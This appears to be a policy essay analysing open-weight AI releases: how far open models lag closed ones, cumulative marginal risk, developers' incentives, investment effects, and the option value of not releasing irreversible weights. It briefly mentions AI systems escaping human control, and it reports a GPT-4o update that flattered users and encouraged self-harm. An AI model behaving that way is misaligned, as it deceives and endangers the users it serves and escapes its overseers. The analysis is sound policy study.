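The gap between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models have trained on some of the public questions, or on very similar ones, which makes their models look better than they are. But outside companies often host the open models during private tests, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The same analysis finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI's results for 2025 and 2026 suggest that it has shrunk instead, so there is no clear trend.

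A single figure for the lag can mislead, because under Raschka's method the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is a rough guide to how long opportunistic users must wait, since they depend on what others publish. It is a less useful guide for a spy agency, which might steal a closed model within weeks, or for a hospital that can download a large model but has nowhere to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model in September that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fitted on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.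 The lag is therefore longer than four months for anyone who wants a model on their own machine, whether to protect patients' records or to hide a crime.

### Does a lag limit the danger?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect of withholding model weights depends on whom it delays, at least for the danger that AI systems escape human control. If closed developers learn to make their models safe and open models are still dangerous, people will have about six months with the safe models to see the danger coming and prepare. Even after that, defenders will have the stronger models. The argument depends on closed developers learning to make their models safe, which, as Alexander says, nobody has yet done.

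He is more worried about criminals, but expects their smaller attacks to give warning of larger ones. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that a government that sees two deaths from such an attack will act before there are thousands. He concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a large one. A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies in circulation, so the warning would help only if it came while the best open model was still fairly weak.

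*Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay from the time of Meta's Llama 2, describes a scenario in which open models are two years behind closed ones, and the whole economy already uses the closed models for protection. Its author, who only half endorsed the argument, thought the lag then was about 20 months. Most estimates today are between two and ten months. The essay also describes a danger that a comparison on release day would miss. An open model may be harmless when paired with the best closed model then available, but become dangerous a few months later when criminals can pair it with a stronger one.

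A lead is useful only if defenders can act within it. Rough estimates can be made from Commey's deployment rates by assuming that defenders get a closed model at once and nobody else gets a substitute until an open model catches up. A defender who takes five months on average to install protection would finish within a four-month lead 57% of the time and within a seven-month lead 77% of the time. For a defender who takes two years on average, those figures fall to 15% and 25%. So the present lead could protect a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it would do little for a hospital with old equipment.

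### Two developers who each change nothing

Marginal reasoning works well when a substitute already exists. When Amazon published Ergo, which scores 323 on the index that Raschka uses, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Unless Ergo is better at some dangerous task or reaches people who cannot run Kimi, Amazon could fairly say that its release added little to the danger.

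The reasoning is weaker when the substitute depends on another developer's future decision. Suppose developers X and Y have equally capable, unpublished models. If either publishes, everyone else loses a net $30 million. A second release of the same capability does no further harm, and each developer gains $2 million by publishing. The table shows the total for society, including the developers.

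| | Y holds back | Y publishes |
|---|---|---|
| X holds back | 0 | −28 |
| X publishes | −28 | −26 |

If X expects Y to publish, X can correctly say that its own release will do no extra harm, and Y can reason the same way about X. Both then publish, and society loses $26 million. Neither feels responsible for any harm, although the two releases together cost other people $30 million.

This result doesn't require selfishness. Even if X and Y care only about society's total, each should publish if the other does, because −26 is better than −28, and hold back if the other holds back. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Publishing risks a loss of 28 for a gain of 2, so a conscientious X should publish only if it is more than 93% sure that Y will, which is much more certainty than "someone else will probably do it" implies.

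Release dates can unravel in a similar way. Suppose X and Y both plan to publish in a year, and each wants to be first. X moves its date a month earlier, which adds only one month of harm. Y then moves to a month before X, and they continue until both publish today. Together, these moves add a year of harm.

### Ten steps of one point each

Small additions can also accumulate when each release is a little more capable than the last. Imagine ten releases in a row, each of which raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point compared with the best open model at the time. Every developer reports truthfully that its marginal risk is one point, and a reviewer who regards one point as negligible approves all ten. The total increase is about ten points. (If each release brings a separate 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one is 9.6%.)

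It is reasonable to compare each release with the previous model, but a mistake to count one point of added risk as zero. If each of the ten releases brought benefits worth more than one point of risk, then together they justified the ten points, and the reviewer was right to approve them. A developer may also err by leaving out the effect of its release on the next one. If a release gives a rival something to match, or makes a slightly stronger model easier to approve, then part of the next point of risk is also a consequence of this release.

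Fixed limits, such as the red lines in DeepSeek's rules, are one way to notice the accumulation, because they don't change as the best open model improves.

### The right comparison for a group

Commey counts rivals' releases among the ways a substitute could become available, and takes the rate of those releases as given. This is correct for a single developer that can't influence the others. But when a government or an industry body makes rules for many developers, its own decision partly determines that rate.

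Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, of which 1.5 comes from rivals' open releases and 0.5 from theft and distillation. By Commey's formula, one developer's release adds 0.14 units to what adversaries have after a year. But if a rule stopped all the developers from publishing, only the 0.5 would remain. Adversaries would therefore have 0.61 units more if every developer published than if none did, which is more than four times the effect of the single release. Opportunistic users, who rely entirely on rivals' releases in this example, would gain 0.22 units from the single release and 1 unit from release by all developers.

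Defenders use rivals' releases too, so considering all the releases together doesn't automatically favour restraint. If defenders' rate is 0.5 and all of it comes from open releases, one developer's decision to publish adds 0.61 units for them, while the developers' joint decision to publish adds a full unit. Anyone who judges releases one at a time will underestimate both the harm and the benefit of open models as a whole.

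Few authorities can decide for every developer. If a government controlled only half of the rivals' releases in the example, withholding them would lower adversaries' rate from 2 to 1.25, so allowing them would be worth 0.29 units to adversaries. An American official considering a rule for American companies should therefore treat Moonshot's releases as given, unless the rule or an agreement with China would change what Moonshot does. But the official should not treat Amazon's releases as given when deciding about Nvidia's, or vice versa.

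## Do developers' incentives lead to too much release, and does release raise total capability?

To predict whether other developers will publish, an official needs to know what they gain by it. Their gains differ from society's partly because some of the money comes at a rival's expense. Suppose a cloud company earns $10 million by publishing a model, $8 million of it from customers who leave a rival. In the notation of the first section, π is +10, but B includes the rival's loss of 8, so the two companies together gain only $2 million. If the release does $5 million of harm and brings no other benefit, the company still publishes, and society loses $3 million.

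A subscription business, like Developer B in the first section, can make the opposite mistake. It counts lower prices as a loss, even though its customers gain the same amount.

### What developers gain by publishing or withholding

Commey points out that hosted access protects more than subscription revenue. It also keeps users dependent on the developer, provides data on how they use the model, and gives the developer some control over products that others build on it. Publishing the weights can set a technical standard, attract users to related products, or turn a rival's expensive product into a cheap commodity.

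Which of these matters most depends on what else the company sells. RedMonk notes that Nvidia sells hardware and IBM sells consulting, so free models help both. Alibaba and Google use models to bring customers to their cloud businesses, and Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising profits. A company that sells little besides access to its own model lacks these other sources of income.

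Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure these incentives with data from Hugging Face and model documentation. Their preliminary estimate is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, future benefits make up the difference, because outsiders adapt an open model, its owner learns from their work, and the owner's next model improves and attracts more users. They did not observe these future benefits but inferred their size by assuming that each company chose the degree of openness that suited it best. A company that released a model by mistake, or to please its government, would therefore appear to expect a large return.

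### Companies that changed course

OpenAI published GPT-2 after first withholding it for stated safety reasons, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and published gpt-oss in 2025. An analyst at RedMonk suspects that companies also came to see scarcity as a way to make money, but that is not OpenAI's explanation.

Meta was more candid about its commercial motives. According to Jamison and Yu, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta released Llama mainly to gain market share and build an ecosystem around itself. In 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed and described it as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it promised the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, but announced a newer version before publishing them.

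Two economic models help explain why a company might keep its best model closed and release a weaker one openly, as OpenAI now does. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer that opens its model gives up direct revenue in return for indirect benefits such as a better reputation. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) adds that the further a company is ahead of its open rivals, the more it gains by staying closed.

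Companies can also combine the two strategies by selling hosted access before they publish the weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. It attributes the industry's early delays mainly to safety reviews and most of today's delays to commercial motives.

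### Why Chinese companies publish

President Xi says he supports open source because it promotes innovation and common benefit. Outsiders have suggested many other motives, but there is little evidence for them. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, as saying of the Chinese laboratories that "we honestly don't know why".

Webster suggests that publicity helps start-ups raise money and recruit staff, and that people who use Alibaba's models may later buy its cloud services. The Chinese government may welcome the goodwill abroad and the pressure on expensive American companies. Webster also points to a chip shortage, which makes it hard for a company to serve its users while training its next model.

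Moonshot's experience fits this last explanation. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A company that can't serve more customers gives up little revenue by letting others serve them.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese labs, gives the shortage of computing capacity less weight. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports his guess that about three quarters of the Chinese government's tolerance of open releases comes from blindness to the risks. He attributes the rest largely to the shortage, which would make the releases partly an unintended result of American export controls.

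If the chip shortage is the main reason Chinese companies publish their models, they may publish less once they have enough chips. There are already signs of a change. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes Moonshot's latest licence as an attempt to earn more while keeping the reputation that openness brings. Alderson observes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba increasingly offers models first, or only, as a hosted service. State support could work against this trend. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion national fund helps subsidise Chinese developers.

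### Openness in a research race

The models so far treat openness as a way to earn money, but a developer may care more about staying ahead. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a winner-takes-all race, so each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival. If developer i opens its model, outsiders' contributions move it forward by δᵢ, and each rival j moves forward by Δᵢⱼ. Opening is worthwhile if δᵢ is larger than the improvement in the best rival's position.

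In a hypothetical race, developer A is at 100 points, B at 95 and C at 80. Each would gain 4 points by releasing its own model's weights.

| Developer that opens | Gain for A | Gain for B | Gain for C | Does it open? | Addition to total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 100 | 4 | 6 | 8 | No | 18 |
| B, at 95 | 5 | 4 | 6 | No | 15 |
| C, at 80 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes | 7 |

C releases its weights because it gains 4 points and the leader gains only 1. A keeps its weights closed because B would gain more from a release than A would. This agrees with Mladenovic and colleagues' finding that developers who are behind have more reason to release their weights. Leaders can learn little from these developers, who still benefit from outside help and a better reputation.

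Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress. In the example, total progress rises from 275 to 282 when C opens, but would reach 315 if all three did. By this measure, developers who decide separately therefore open too little. The paper also gives a condition under which self-interest maximises total progress, but that condition only restates when a developer would choose to open. The model's equations imply that total progress is highest when everyone opens, as long as no release reduces anyone's progress.

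This result cannot show whether developers release too much, because the model leaves out misuse. It does imply that, in a race of this kind, the developers who gain most from publishing usually don't have the most dangerous models, since the leaders stay closed. But a developer only a few months behind may still have a more dangerous model than any already published.

### When a duty to be open helps or hurts

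If developers publish too little, a government might require them to be more open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines how a developer would change its prices in response. In its two-period setup, an established developer supplies a model to a business that builds an application on it, and a rival enters in the second period with its own model. The established developer chooses a high or low fee and a degree of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights.

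Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. Against this, the business learns from using the first model, and that experience makes it cheaper to stay. If k is the strength of this learning, the business stays when

k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period.

When learning is weak, the developer does best by being fully open, charging the high fee and letting the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer but still charges the high fee. When learning is stronger still, the developer charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model more and gains enough experience to stay despite greater openness.

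The table applies the paper's formulas to illustrative values. Welfare is the three firms' total profits plus the benefit to users.

| Strength of learning (k) | Fee chosen | Openness chosen (maximum 1.5) | Welfare without a duty | Welfare with full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 58 | 154 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

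At 0.21 the duty more than doubles welfare, because the developer was withholding a great deal to keep its customer. At 0.26 the duty lowers welfare, an outcome the paper calls an openness trap. Under full openness the developer cannot keep the customer, so it no longer has a reason to charge the low fee. It charges 2.5 instead, and first-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1, too little to make up for the loss.

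With these values, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the model's range. It can disappear if the business's experience is also useful with the rival's AI model. The model omits misuse, so even the large gain at 0.21 would not justify publishing a dangerous AI model. It also holds the capability of the underlying AI models fixed, so it can't show how openness affects investment in the next one.

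### Could open models slow the frontier?

Publishing a model raises total capability at first, because more people can use it and other developers can learn from it. It could reduce total capability later if free models take away the revenue that pays for better ones. According to Krywko, Ball warned in July 2026 that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

The economic case for such a warning starts from a pattern described in Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026), in which American companies develop leading models and Chinese companies allegedly distil them and give the results away. Semafor considers this unsustainable for the American companies. If the open models do depend on closed ones, a fall in investment at the frontier would eventually slow progress in both.

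An earlier essay, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, contains a simple model of the effect on investment, in which a closed company's revenue depends on how far its AI model leads the best open one. Suppose each point of lead is worth $1 million a month, the company's current model scores 100, and it could train one that scores 120.

| Score of the best open model | Monthly revenue from the present model | Monthly revenue from the new model | Gain from training it |
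|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 95 | $5 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| 110 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

If the open model improves from 90 to 95, the company's present revenue halves, but its gain from training the new model stays the same. That gain shrinks only once the open model overtakes the company's current one. If the new model costs the equivalent of $15 million a month, the company would train it with the open model at 90 or 95, but not in the third case, where the open model is ahead of its current one. By this reasoning, Kimi K3 gave the leading companies little reason to stop training new models, because it trailed their best ones. A company that pays for training out of current revenue could still run short of money.

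But revenue may not rise in proportion to the lead. If customers would pay almost as much for a small lead as for a large one, a company would aim to stay just ahead of the open models. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which lower the price of old treatments and lead drug companies to concentrate on new ones. One reader commenting on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* agreed that open models probably weaken the profit motive but thought they could strengthen governments' strategic reasons to race.

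Open releases widen access now but may slow the frontier, and either effect can be larger. In a made-up example, the best closed model scores 100 and half of all users have access to it. The other half rely on open models, which are 10 points behind if developers keep releasing weights and 30 behind if they don't. The average score across users is then 95 with releases and 85 without. If the frontier would advance by 10 points a year without releases but only 8 with them, the advantage of releasing disappears after five years. If it would still advance by 9.5 with them, the advantage lasts 20 years.

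A higher average isn't necessarily better. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count a slower frontier as a benefit of open weights, while someone who wants faster progress would count it as a drawback.

### Evidence on prices, revenue and investment

Open models put less pressure on prices at the frontier than their low price per token suggests. Ball himself noted that Kimi K3 uses many tokens and might not be cheap to run. It costs an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported in The Decoder. Companies with closed models still earn most of the money on OpenRouter.

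The reaction to DeepSeek offers some evidence on investment. RedMonk recalls that Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value after DeepSeek's releases in the winter of 2024–25, as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips. The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) reports that technology companies then spent heavily on even more AI hardware. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues in Big Technology that cheaper tokens raise demand for computing because people use so many more of them.

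Open releases have not stopped investment, but they may have slowed it. Nobody knows how much companies would have spent without them. Hardware spending is also an imperfect measure of frontier research, because companies buy chips to run existing models too. A company's revenue from hosting Kimi K3, for example, doesn't fund OpenAI's next model.

Closed companies could also respond by selling less access. Semafor suggests that they might keep their best models secret and use them to build their own software businesses. This would make distillation harder and protect their revenue. The best models could then keep improving while the models available to everyone else fell further behind.

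### A closer race

Bostrom (2016) considered several of these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before today's language models existed. He wrote mainly about publishing source code and research, so his conclusions apply to weights only by analogy. He thought that one laboratory becoming more open would probably speed up progress a little, because others could build on its work. The effect of a general rule of openness was less clear, since it might also reduce the profits that fund research. He cited an economic model in which even a charitable release can slow innovation by displacing too much commercial research.

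He considered the effect on speed fairly weak and worried more about how close the competitors would be. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make an advanced system controllable after finishing the rest of the work. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but one with a month's lead may have to choose between safety and staying in front. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

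Most estimates in the previous section put open models two to ten months behind closed ones, so a six-month pause could use up much or all of a leader's advantage over them. Open weights could therefore make the race more dangerous even if they slowed the frontier. Bostrom also saw a benefit in a closer race, because it makes a monopoly on advanced AI less likely.

### Who can run a released model

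Bostrom expected that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power also limits what people can do with published weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. The cloud provider Hyperstack explains that this is because the model runs more efficiently when many processors share fast connections.

Kimi K3 can run on less hardware than recommended. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives instructions for using eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X processors. Eight of either have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 1.5 terabytes of weights. But this is data-centre equipment, and Semafor puts the cost of a cluster for the most capable version at several million dollars. That is probably too expensive for a small hospital or a lone criminal,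 though a spy agency or a large bank could buy one.

Someone who can't buy the hardware can rent access by the task. Commey reports AISI's price estimates for a simulated attack on a computer network that used 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices for the model alone, not the attacker's labour or anything else an attack requires, but they suggest that the price of hardware does little to stop a person who can find a willing host. Renting does, however, bring back an intermediary who could monitor requests and refuse some.

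A release also doesn't create any new chips. In the short run, a chip running Kimi K3 can't run something else, so total capability rises by less than you would expect from the number of downloads. But a release can put existing chips to better use. When Moonshot ran out of capacity, publication allowed other companies to serve K3 on their own chips.

Over time, developers can also make smaller models from a large one. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six distilled versions alongside R1, some small enough to run on modest hardware. A hospital that can't run K3 may therefore benefit from a smaller model based on it, though that model will be less capable than the full model a well-equipped attacker can use.

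## What changes when a release cannot be undone

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't take it back once it is published. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Their work supports the common belief that an irreversible step deserves extra caution, provided that the decision-maker learns something while waiting.

### Option value

The original question was whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict development. Someone who preserves a valley can still develop it later if the evidence turns out favourable, but flooding it removes that choice. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open, which exists even for people who aren't risk-averse, quasi-option value. Later writers often shorten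 this to option value.

Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year, now known as the irreversibility effect. A rational person who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), and their subjects' choices strongly supported it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business. Their 1994 book considers a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The firm is like someone with a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the factory has to earn enough to make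 up for losing it. A developer with an unpublished model also holds an option, and publishing the model uses it up.

### A two-period example

Suppose publishing a model benefits society by 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does harm of 70 in the second period if it is public by then. These figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting. In all but the last row of the table, any danger becomes known by the end of the first period, whatever the developer does.

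| Choice | Total if the model is safe (80%) | Total if it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with recall possible | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Publish now, with recall impossible | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, with hosted access worth 4 in the first period | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Wait, when only open release reveals the danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If recall were possible, the developer would publish at once and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Without recall, publishing now is worth only 6. This is positive, so publishing would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 8 because the developer then publishes the model only if it has proved safe. Offering hosted access while waiting raises the value of waiting to 12.

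In the last row, the answer reverses, and publishing now is better than waiting. If the danger shows only once people have the weights, a developer that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Publishing then would bring a benefit of 10 and an average harm of 14, so the developer would never publish, and waiting is worth 0, compared with 6 for publishing now. The case for waiting therefore depends on being able to learn about the danger without releasing the weights. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

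Learning can also be partial. If there is a probability q that a dangerous model shows its danger during the wait, and the developer publishes whenever no danger appears, waiting is worth

10(1 − 0.2q) − 14(1 − q) = 12q − 4.

This exceeds 6 only if q is above 83%, so a test that misses a quarter of dangerous models would not justify the delay in this example unless the developer also offered hosted access.

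Hosted access can be a reason not to publish even if nobody learns anything. If hosted access were worth 4 in each period, keeping the model hosted throughout would bring 8, which is again more than 6. But this is an argument for hosting the model permanently, and it fails if hosted access is worth less than 3 per period.

Publishing now can be better than waiting even when release is irreversible. If the harm were 50 instead of 70, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 8. The two options are equally good when the harm is 60. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never said an irreversible action must be wrong. The loss of flexibility counts against acting, but large enough benefits can outweigh it.

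### How much the option is worth

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the environmental economists and Dixit and Pindyck defined different quantities, which Fisher had thought were the same. The environmental economists' quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, waiting is worth 8 with learning and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 8. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures what people gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to publish now or never. The now-or-never choice is worth 6, so that gain is 8 − 6, or 2.

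The smaller figure, 2, is more useful for a decision about release because it is the most that society should give up to keep the choice open. If waiting caused other losses greater than 2, such as missed research that requires the weights, publishing now would be better. Quoting the 8 would exaggerate the case for waiting by a factor of four. With hosted access in the first period, waiting is better than publishing now by 6.

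### Can developers learn without releasing?

Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when information arrives without development, and dependent when only development produces it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest for plants with medical uses without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common when the uncertainty was about environmental damage, and that even dependent learning may need only a little development, such as a few exploratory wells.

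Two economic studies of AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn about a new technology's risks as time passes, even if few of them use it. Each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the chance that the technology will cause one. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. Adoption should often be slower still for a technology that improves quickly, because the possible damage grows with its abilities.

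The value of waiting then depends on how soon a disaster would become apparent. Suppose people initially see a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster would take two years on average to appear. By the formula Acemoglu and Lensman use, two years without a disaster would lower that estimate to about 8%. If the average were 20 years, the same two years would lower it only to about 18%, so letting time pass is a poor way to learn about rare catastrophes.

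Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people discover harms only through use. Wider adoption then makes it more likely that people notice a problem early. This favours moving fast if adoption is reversible, but otherwise the best course may be to start with partial adoption.

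To illustrate his model, suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 30 per period. The chance of noticing a danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Without discounting, immediate full adoption is worth 8 over two periods if people can reverse it and 2 if they can't. Waiting one period and then adopting fully is worth 1, because nobody learns anything during the wait. When adoption is irreversible, the best choice is to start with 58% adoption and move to full adoption only if no danger appears, which is worth about 3.

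A developer can't usefully publish 58% of a model's weights. It can offer hosted access to a growing number of people, or publish a smaller model first. Like exploratory wells, these steps let the developer learn more before it commits to a full release, though it can reverse only the hosted access.

It seems that developers can discover much of what matters about a model's dangers through independent learning, which doesn't require releasing the weights. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how well it did, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox after Z.ai published the model, but Z.ai could have arranged such a test beforehand. A developer can also learn from how people use a model it hosts, as Anthropic did from the users it banned.

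A laboratory has more trouble predicting what the public will do with the files, because nobody can fully test in advance what thousands of programmers will build from a model over two years, or how many people will misuse it when they have no account that can be suspended. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. But a laboratory could learn a good deal about public use by releasing a weaker model. The argument for publishing the strongest model in order to learn is therefore weak, unless its dangers differ in kind from those of its predecessors.

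### What a developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with the company's larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't make anyone switch.

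A browser maker can automatically install security patches on most of its users' computers, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't do this for the copies people have downloaded. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs don't help much either, since anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

Economists often recommend taxing harmful activities. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes tailored to each sector could slow the adoption of a risky technology to the ideal pace. But a government can tax use only if someone can observe it. It could tax the companies that host open models, and it could charge developers when they publish a model. It has no practical way to tax models run on private machines, and the people most likely to do harm have the most reason to run them there.

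The harm can also grow after release, as users retrain a model, combine it with other software and publish the results, often in several countries. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They add that each modification makes it harder to establish who is responsible for the harm. The developer had the best chance to prevent this harm, but had to decide whether to release the model before any of it occurred.

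### How far other technologies can be undone

Few technologies are completely reversible. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The withdrawal protected future patients but did nothing for those the drug had already injured. Technologies also differ in how much work they take to keep going, as the table shows.

| Technology | How people can stop it | What remains |
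|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | The provider switches it off | Its past outputs, and any stolen or distilled copies |
| Medicine | The maker ends sales and recalls stock | Injuries to past patients |
| Solar geoengineering | Whoever sprays the particles stops | Cooling that fades within a year or two, perhaps followed by rapid warming |
| Released organism, such as Australia's rabbits | Hunting, fences or disease, which rarely remove all of it | A breeding population |
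| Open-weight model | Websites and hosting companies stop offering it | Private copies that work as well as before |

Geoengineering by spraying particles stops working unless the spraying continues, but stopping could still be dangerous. If greenhouse gases had kept building up while the particles masked their effect, the missing warming would return much faster than it would have developed without the particles. Climate scientists call this termination shock. A country might therefore be physically able to stop spraying but afraid of the consequences.

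Hosted AI could also become hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning. The obstacle in that case is dependence on the technology. Open weights add a technical obstacle, because even a government willing to accept the disruption couldn't find every copy.

Open weights are more like rabbits than particles, but rabbits breed without help, while a model does nothing until someone supplies a computer and electricity. Casper and colleagues note that ending a model's official distribution can make it much less accessible. The effect is probably greatest for the largest models. Most people who use Kimi K3 rent access to it, so if the hosting companies dropped it, many users would lose it even though the files still existed. A well-funded criminal group with its own hardware would keep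 its access, and anyone running a small model on a laptop would keep that model.

Because a release can't be undone, the developer most willing to release decides for everyone, as in Weitzman's model, and no developer can preserve the option to wait by itself. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 8 only if every other developer with an equivalent model also waits. If any of them releases at the start, everyone gets the 6 that comes with immediate release.

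### Withholding can have lasting costs too

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards. If a hospital could have used an open model to prevent a death this year, publishing the model next year won't bring the patient back. Sunstein writes that people may call a choice irreversible because it closes off later options or because it destroys something unique, such as a species. The death is a grave and permanent loss, but the developer can still publish the model after waiting.

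Withholding a model's weights may also take away options. If a few companies control the best AI for long enough, they may gain so much money and political influence that no later release could restore competition. Commey's model includes a one-time deduction for open release, and it also allows for one-time losses under controlled access, such as political capture of the provider or a failure that hits all its customers at once. Commey sets these controlled-access losses at zero in the main case and varies them in other runs. Anyone who appeals to irreversibility should count the lasting losses from both release and withholding, and nobody has yet measured either.

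A closed model may also be leaked or stolen. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. If a dangerous model is stolen, society may suffer the harm without getting the benefits of publication. In the two-period example, a theft that did as much damage as an open release would cause an average loss of 14. A 10% chance of such a theft would reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 6.6. Publishing now would be better than waiting if the chance of theft exceeded about 14%, or about 43% if the developer offered hosted access in the meantime.

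These thresholds are probably too low, because most thefts would do less damage than a release. A spy agency that stole a model might keep it secret, so opportunistic criminals would never get it. The example's assumption fits better if the thief posts the files online. The possibility of theft is also a reason to improve security, which would protect both the model and the option to wait.

### How quickly old weights lose their danger

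The danger from a released model may decline even though copies of it last indefinitely. A model that can find security holes in the browsers of 2026 will be much less useful to criminals once developers have fixed those holes and users have installed the fixes. Bernardi and colleagues call such changes adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm from a given capability without changing who has the capability.

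In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the emails, or limit how many people can see sensitive files. None of these measures requires deleting the model. Bernardi and colleagues add that adaptation usually needs deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths on British roads, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people learned to be careful around cars.

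How fast a model becomes less dangerous has a large effect on the total harm. Let H be the yearly harm at release, r the discount rate and a the rate at which the harm shrinks. The present value of all future harm is then

H / (r + a).

Suppose H is $10 million and r is 5%. If the harm stays constant, the total is $200 million. If it halves every year, a is 0.69 and the total is about $13 million. But if the harm doubles every year for two years, as people improve the model and learn to misuse it, and then halves every year, the total is about $89 million.

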